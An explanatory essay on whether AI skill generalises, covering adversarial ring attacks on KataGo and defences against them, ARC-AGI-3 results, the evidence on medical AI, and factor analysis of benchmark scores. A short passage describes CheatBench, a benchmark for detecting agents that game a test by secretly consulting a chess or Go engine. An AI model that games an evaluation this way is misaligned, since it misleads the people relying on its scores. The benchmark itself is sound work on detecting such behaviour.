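KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human professional, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary played many games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

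The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead on points, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing so early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

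The adversary itself is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, to see whether the original type caused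 the weakness.

| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on more positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
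| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring. People find them about equally easy to handle, but a defence that worked against one often failed against the next. KataGo seems never to have learned the general idea of a ring-shaped group, which amateurs pick up easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent shares its habits may rarely see the positions that expose its mistakes.

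The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh attacker that won 81% of games in the table won only 4% when the defended program used 4,096 search steps. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version also fell from 65% to 27% with more search. The attackers also had advantages that an ordinary opponent lacks. They could consult a copy of the program as often as they liked, and training the original ring adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

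Even so, KataGo played the public for years before anyone exploited the ring. A long record of superhuman results against ordinary opponents can hide a mistake that a beginner would avoid. This is a strong reason not to infer reliability from average performance, especially where someone could gain by making a system fail, but it's a weaker reason to feel safe from AI, because a program can do plenty of harm before anyone finds its weakness.

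### General-purpose models at unfamiliar games

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which beat Pokémon FireRed, uses the same network for every game. But a win by a language model doesn't always show skill at the game. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that exploit loopholes, includes 30 hard chess puzzles and 20 Go positions. The agent starts from a favourable position against Stockfish or KataGo, which the instructions describe as another AI agent. The instructions don't explicitly forbid help from a chess or Go engine, but the benchmark is meant to measure the agent's own play. The agent can open files, send requests to other software and restart the game up to six times, so the result alone doesn't show how it won.

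A general system can make up for some of its weaknesses by using narrow systems as tools. For example, an agent that is allowed to run the chess engine Stockfish can play superhuman chess even if it would play badly alone.

ARC-AGI-3 better tests whether skill carries over, because its games are new to the player. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% after the benchmark came out in March 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, and wrote some puzzles as algebra, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

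In September, GPT-6 Astra almost completed the benchmark with OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that even models able to solve the games would need far more trial and error than people.

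AlphaZero needed millions of practice games to master each new game, whereas Astra worked out the rules during play, wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand and soon played more efficiently than most people. Astra does much better than AlphaZero on Chollet's measure, how efficiently a system acquires skills, if we count only practice at the game itself. If we also count Astra's training on enormous amounts of text and other tasks, the two are much harder to compare.

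Scores still depend heavily on the harness. Faisal reports results for ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The best scores come from harnesses that also preserve the model's earlier reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
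| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap suggests that these models can work out nearly all the games but lose track of what they've learned when they have to rely on their own notes. That would be a serious limitation in a long project, although developers can evidently reduce it a lot without training a new model.

The games may no longer be so unfamiliar. Developers have known the format since March and could have trained their models on the public games or on imitations. Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising that kind of puzzle. Results on the older ARC-AGI-2 support this concern. The winning entry in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) scored 24% on the private test. A year later, Faisal reports, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The two leaderboards aren't strictly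 comparable, but a model that small is far from being a general-purpose language model, so a moderate score on these puzzles doesn't require general capability.

One of the strongest contest entries on ARC-AGI-3 did not train its network on the test games, so practice on them can't explain its score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the system, which uses a freely available language model and runs on a single graphics card without internet access. It tests guesses about each game in short bursts of moves, then saves the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any useful code in files. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices, not the language model alone.

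The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence against the claim that AI skill at one game never carries over to another, but weaker evidence about work in general. ARC Prize points out that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, because each has a fixed goal and the same action always has the same effect. It hopes to release its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. That benchmark will test whether models can both apply known ideas and come up with new ones.

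## From diagnostic accuracy to medical care

Reading a scan, like playing a game, has a clear measure of success. The patient either has a tumour or doesn't, so once doctors know which, researchers can mark thousands of a system's answers. But a good score helps patients only if the system is also accurate on the ordinary people who come to a hospital, and a doctor or patient makes good use of its answer. Even a better decision may not change how the patient fares, for instance if they would have recovered anyway. Medical AI has lost some of its advantage at each of these steps.

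### Chosen cases and ordinary patients

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. IBM then sold Watson for Oncology, a version that recommended cancer treatments and was trained with help from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, this was partly because Watson was trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real records. In a test case about a man with severe bleeding, Watson recommended a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding. Winning the quiz showed that Watson could find facts in text, which is only a small part of choosing a treatment.

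Developers of image-reading systems had better data, because hospitals store huge numbers of real scans. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that such tools can lose as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy at hospitals that didn't supply the training data. Those hospitals may use slightly different equipment, for example. Developers also tend to leave out blurry images and cases on which experts disagree, which makes test sets easier than a normal day's work. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

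A chosen set of cases can also make doctors look less accurate than they are. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies of AI for reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The review measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a reader gives a random cancer case a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. When radiologists read mammograms selected for research, AI scored 0.87 and they scored 0.81. When researchers instead used radiologists' past decisions on consecutive women in screening programmes, AI and radiologists did about equally well. Radiologists may read differently when they know they are being tested. Mousa mentions a study of 27 radiologists that found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy on real patients.

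General-purpose language models now do very well on hard diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. The researchers tested the system on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. It started with a few sentences about each patient and had to request every further fact or test result, which a second model supplied from the full case. The most accurate version, which used OpenAI's o3, got 85.5% of the diagnoses right. Twenty-one doctors averaged 20% on the 56 most recent cases.

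MAI-DxO did about as well on those 56 cases as on the rest. Most of them were published after the models' training data ended, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. But the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. The journal picks cases that are difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease in somebody who didn't have one.

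Google has tested its conversational system, AMIE, on more ordinary patients. In an earlier paper, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Google's researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases and found its treatment decisions at least as good as theirs. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on people with urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. This version ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini models with no extra medical training. It interviewed each patient by text up to five days before the appointment. Doctors watched the conversations on a shared screen and never had to stop one.

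The final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion for 56% of the 98 patients in the analysis, among its top three for 75%, and among its top seven for 90%. Other doctors rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans alongside those of the clinic's doctors, without knowing which were which. They found the diagnoses about equally good and the plans equally safe, but thought the clinic doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

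AMIE did this without being able to examine patients, as the clinic's doctors could. But the study excluded emergencies, pregnant women and people with mental health problems, and its patients were younger than the clinic's usual ones. The doctors also received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before each appointment, so their diagnoses weren't fully independent of it. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so in some of those cases AMIE may have been given credit for agreeing with a doctor who had read its suggestions.

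### How the same accuracy gives different false alarms

Even if a system is equally accurate everywhere, a positive result is less likely to be correct where fewer people have the disease. Doctors describe a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% for AI-supported breast screening in a Swedish trial.

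Suppose a screening programme and a clinic each give 10,000 women a test with those figures. About 8 in every 1,000 women in the programme have breast cancer, roughly the rate in the Swedish trial. The clinic sees women who already have symptoms, and we assume that 1 in 10 of them has cancer.

| | Screening programme | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 80 | 1,000 |
| Cancers the test flags (80.5%) | 64 | 805 |
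| Women without cancer | 9,920 | 9,000 |
| False alarms (1.5%) | 149 | 135 |
| Share of all alarms that are false | 70% | 14% |

If p is the share of women who have cancer, the share of alarms that are false is 0.015(1 − p) / [0.015(1 − p) + 0.805p]. The number of false alarms is similar in the two places, but there are far fewer real cancers in screening. In practice the sensitivity would change too, because cancers that already cause symptoms tend to be larger and easier to see.

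The same arithmetic applies to MAI-DxO. Its 85.5% accuracy was measured only on patients who were ill, so we can't tell from it how many needless brain scans the system would order for people with ordinary headaches.

### When doctors and patients use the answer

In the 1990s, trials suggested that radiologists found more breast cancers when a program marked suspicious areas on the mammogram. US regulators approved the software in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of mammograms. Mousa describes a study of its use in ordinary practice, which covered 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Doctors at those seven clinics did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer than before.

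The radiologists' trust in the software seems to have been part of the problem. In a 2004 trial, specialists who could see the program's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the program had missed, apparently because many of the specialists assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer.

Even more of a system's accuracy can be lost when members of the public use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) describes a randomised study in which 1,298 British adults were each given one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling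 an ambulance. About three quarters consulted one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search.

When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. People without a model chose the right action about as often and named a relevant condition more often.

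Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with an incomplete description. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users often failed to pick the right one. The models could also be inconsistent. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

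Bean and colleagues also checked whether a cheaper test would have revealed the problem. They replaced the people with language models playing patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients' results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard, and neither did the models' scores on medical exam questions.

The study's data come from autumn 2024, and all three models are now out of date. Evidence on newer models is mixed. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home. A later re-run on newer models, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes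 some such failures to the format of the questions.

People with some medical training seem to get much more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right and those without one got 32.4%. This is consistent with Bean and colleagues' findings, because medical students know which symptoms matter and can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The students also worked from written cases, so they didn't have to notice the symptoms themselves.

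Better design could do some of this for untrained users. Researchers working with the Google Health app built an assistant that prepares people for a doctor's appointment by asking about their symptoms and helping them list their questions. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), with 802 US adults, both clinicians and users rated it above a plain chatbot. The two systems used the same model, so the difference must have come from how the assistant ran the conversation. The researchers have not yet tested whether the appointments go better or the patients end up healthier.

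### Whether patients are better off

The strongest evidence that AI can help patients comes from the Swedish screening trial, which enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial used Transpara, a narrow system that looks for signs of cancer in breast images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists in spotting cancers. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

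| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, which also reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. False alarms did not increase. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups among the first 80,033 women.

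The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that come to light before the next screening or within two years of the last one. These are a better guide to benefit than the number of cancers found, because a programme can find more cancers just by picking up harmless ones. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). Gommers and colleagues did show, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

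The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The trial's figure is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have prevented serious disease in some women, while others may have had slow cancers that would never have harmed them. The European position paper leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Confirming this would take many years of data on deaths.

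Transpara did much better than the software of the 1990s at nearly the same task. It was probably more accurate, but it was also used to choose which mammograms a second radiologist should read, whereas the older programs only marked films. The trial can't separate the effect of better accuracy from the effect of this added use.

Transpara doesn't need to be general to be valuable, because people do the rest of the work. Staff take the images, radiologists decide which women to call back, and surgeons operate. A screening programme also repeats the same task tens of thousands of times, so a small improvement in each reading adds up. This benefit isn't evidence that Transpara could read a chest X-ray or talk to a patient.

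General-purpose models can do both, but their effect on patients' health is less clear. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treated the patients. About half of the officers used a records system in which a language model commented on their notes as they worked. Expert reviewers judged that these officers were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

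Some of the model's good advice went unused. In 1,000 cases where the model had raised its most serious kind of alert, reviewers rated about 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and not at all in 23%. There was also little room for improvement, since treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues note that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in rare events such as deaths. The model cost about four US cents per patient, so even a benefit too small for this trial to detect could be worth paying for.

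AMIE has no comparable results yet. Google is working with the healthcare provider Included Health on a nationwide randomised study in real-world virtual care, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the number of active radiologists in the US had grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers couldn't find enough of them. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists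 obsolete* (Radiology Business) reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since the forecast.

Hinton has since said that he was talking only about analysing images. The Swedish trial shows that he was partly right about that, but radiologists do much more. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching and advising other doctors.

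Faster reading can also create more work. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive at plain X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans. Hospitals didn't lay any of them off, because doctors ordered more scans once the results came back sooner. AI may now be having a similar effect. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the growing demand to AI tools that make imaging cheaper and faster, though an ageing population also needs more scans.

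Rules also protect radiologists' jobs. The US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks that AI could already replace "a great deal of" radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI isn't ready to do so on any meaningful scale. While the law requires a doctor, we can't tell who is right by counting radiologists. The failed forecast is good evidence that AI can excel at one task without replacing a whole job, but it tells us little about how well AI reads scans.

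### Permission in stages

Regulators have let a few systems work without a doctor, but so far only within tight limits. One is IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. According to Mousa, the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the clinic must supply two sufficiently sharp photographs of the inside of each eye. If the images are too poor, the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. Such limits are easier to write for a narrow system, because its developers know in advance what it will have to do.

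Utah is trying a different method, loosening the limits as evidence comes in. The state had already let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so its mistakes are unlikely to do serious harm.

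This is a sensible way to catch common mistakes, but it's much weaker against rare ones. If the AI made a particular mistake with 1 patient in 100, it would almost certainly make it at least once among the first 500 (1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%). If it made the mistake with 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that it made no such mistake among the first 500 (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). Doctors could then find it only through the weekly samples.

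## Do AI abilities rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. A doctor who is good at difficult diagnoses, for example, would probably also beat the average person on a vocabulary or arithmetic test. Spearman proposed that the tests all draw on one underlying ability, which he called general intelligence, or g. If AI models resemble people in this respect, a model's high score in one field is a reason to expect high scores in others.

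### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Spearman's method, factor analysis, starts from the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of +1 means that scores on the two tests rise exactly in step, 0 means that they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. The method then looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce those correlations. The simplest version has only one:

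score on test j = λ_j g + e_j

Researchers first rescale the scores on every test to have an average of 0 and the same spread. The loading λ_j is how strongly the score on test j depends on g, and e_j is whatever affects that test alone. In this model, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with memory, and arithmetic correlates 0.56 with memory. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for memory reproduce all three correlations (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for example). The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance, or spread, in its scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, so g accounts for about 65% of the variance overall.

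With three tests, a single-factor model has as many loadings as correlations to fit, so a good fit is little evidence for a single factor. Twelve tests have 66 correlations but only 12 loadings, so a single factor may fit them badly. Researchers must then decide whether to add another. Under one common rule, parallel analysis, they keep a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the matching factor does in at least 95% of random data sets of the same size.

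In people, the leading dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Psychologists still disagree about why. Spearman thought g was a real mental capacity. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests happened to share some of them. Both accounts fit the statistics, so finding a general factor doesn't show what causes it.

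### What researchers found in language models

Language models fit the pattern more closely than people do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on benchmarks in other categories nearly as well as on benchmarks in the same category.

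Researchers agree less about whether models also have separate abilities. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews earlier work by Burnell, Hao and colleagues, by Ilić and Gignac, and by Maimon and colleagues, and adds a new analysis.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 1 |
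| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| Zhu, 2026 | 96 | 12 | 1 |

Some of the disagreement arises because Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule for keeping factors than parallel analysis and had far more benchmarks in which to find them.

Zhu's study shows how much can depend on the kind of test. It used 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Four of them are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with tools. Zhu tested whether these four measure anything that the academic benchmarks miss, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The sample was 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

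In one test, parallel analysis kept only the general factor. If the economic benchmarks measured a separate ability, they should have formed a factor of their own.

In the other test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and tried to predict them from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models, while three factors, which Zhu calculated without the hidden benchmark, explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and a similar one appeared for the academic benchmarks. But the factors did better than the average only with linear methods, which made the best predictions, and did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees.

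Zhu thinks the two tests disagree because 96 configurations are too few to reveal a weak second factor but enough to detect a slightly better prediction. If so, models have some separate abilities, but these matter much less than what the scores have in common. For the 77% result, the 11 remaining benchmarks included the other three economic ones, so Zhu did not show that academic scores alone predict scores on imitation work that well.

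When abilities are so closely related, a model's answers to a few questions can help predict its scores on many tasks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 65 models to about 110,000 questions. Their program then gave a new model just 16 questions, choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers, and predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Predictions based on several abilities were better than those based on one, as Zhu also found. But the program already had estimates of each question's difficulty from other models' answers, so this doesn't show that anyone could predict scores on a completely new kind of task.

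A high benchmark score is weaker evidence of the particular ability the benchmark is named after. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 freely downloadable models on four well-known tests of common sense, such as Physical IQA, which asks about everyday objects. It also tested them on eight tasks that need the same kind of unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and keeping track of what somebody wrongly believes. Some of the scores rose together, but no correlation remained statistically significant after the study allowed for each model's size, its family and its scores on benchmarks that have little to do with common sense.

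The commonsense scores did improve predictions for unfamiliar model families on two tasks, false beliefs and the plausibility of physical events, with smaller or less consistent gains on some others. Scores on social benchmarks correlated more strongly with success at social tasks than at other tasks, but the other commonsense benchmarks predicted success at social tasks just as well. Across all fields combined, benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks from their own field than with tasks from other fields. The study had few models relative to its number of controls, one of its tasks had only 31 questions, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones it used. Still, it's a reason to treat a good score on a "common sense" benchmark mainly as a sign of general capability.

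### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number should fairly summarize each model's scores. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Combining them is difficult because models have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, and older models were never tested on the new ones. Recent models also get nearly everything right on the early benchmarks.

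Epoch AI solves this with item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. The formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates models slightly above that difficulty from models slightly below it.

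For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 has a capability of 150, which is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or about 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so GPT-5's expected score is 59%. A model would need to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML.

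Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them all together:

1. **Collect scores.** A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% says little about how capable the model is.
2. **Fit the formula.** A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best explain all the scores. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test put both models on the same scale, and the program can then place the easy and hard tests on it too.
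3. **Fix the scale.** The formula depends only on differences, so the numbers could start anywhere. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

When a model's benchmark scores imply different levels of capability, its index value usually falls somewhere between them. For example, a model's score of 72% on ARC-AGI would by itself imply a capability of 150, while its score of 40% on WeirdML would imply about 140. The index value alone wouldn't show that the model was better at one benchmark than the other.

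Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. They used one because it was simple and worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained an average of 71% of the differences between models. Some of the remaining errors formed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted with images.

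Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed a similar set of scores and found that the leading dimension accounted for about half the variance. A second dimension, barely distinguishable from chance, combined strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because it resembled the profile of Claude models. That pattern had partly faded by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models were still unusually good at software for their overall level, but that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their overall level in mathematics.

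The index is useful for comparing language models with one another, though its units may not be equal. It isn't designed to measure narrow systems. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field. Stockfish could not get a score at all, because it can't attempt four of the benchmarks. Factor analysis has the same limitation, since nearly all the models in these studies are language models that developers trained to do many things. A strong general factor among them is not evidence of what a chess engine's victory implies.

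### Why correlation is not generality

Even among language models, a general factor doesn't show that any model is general. Imagine three models that take two tests:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 15% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 25% |

Each gain of 30 points on test A comes with a gain of 10 points on test B, so the correlation is 1 and a single factor accounts for all the variance. Yet the best model fails three quarters of test B. Correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are, because the calculation subtracts each test's average first.

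Models can also be excellent at two tests on which their scores are negatively correlated. If three models scored 90%, 92% and 94% on one test and 94%, 92% and 90% on the other, the correlation would be −1. A task that every model fails completely can't affect the general factor, because its scores don't vary. To find out whether a model is general, we have to look at its scores on a wide range of tasks. Dhar and colleagues define generality this way and argue that evaluation doesn't need to assume a hidden trait behind those scores.

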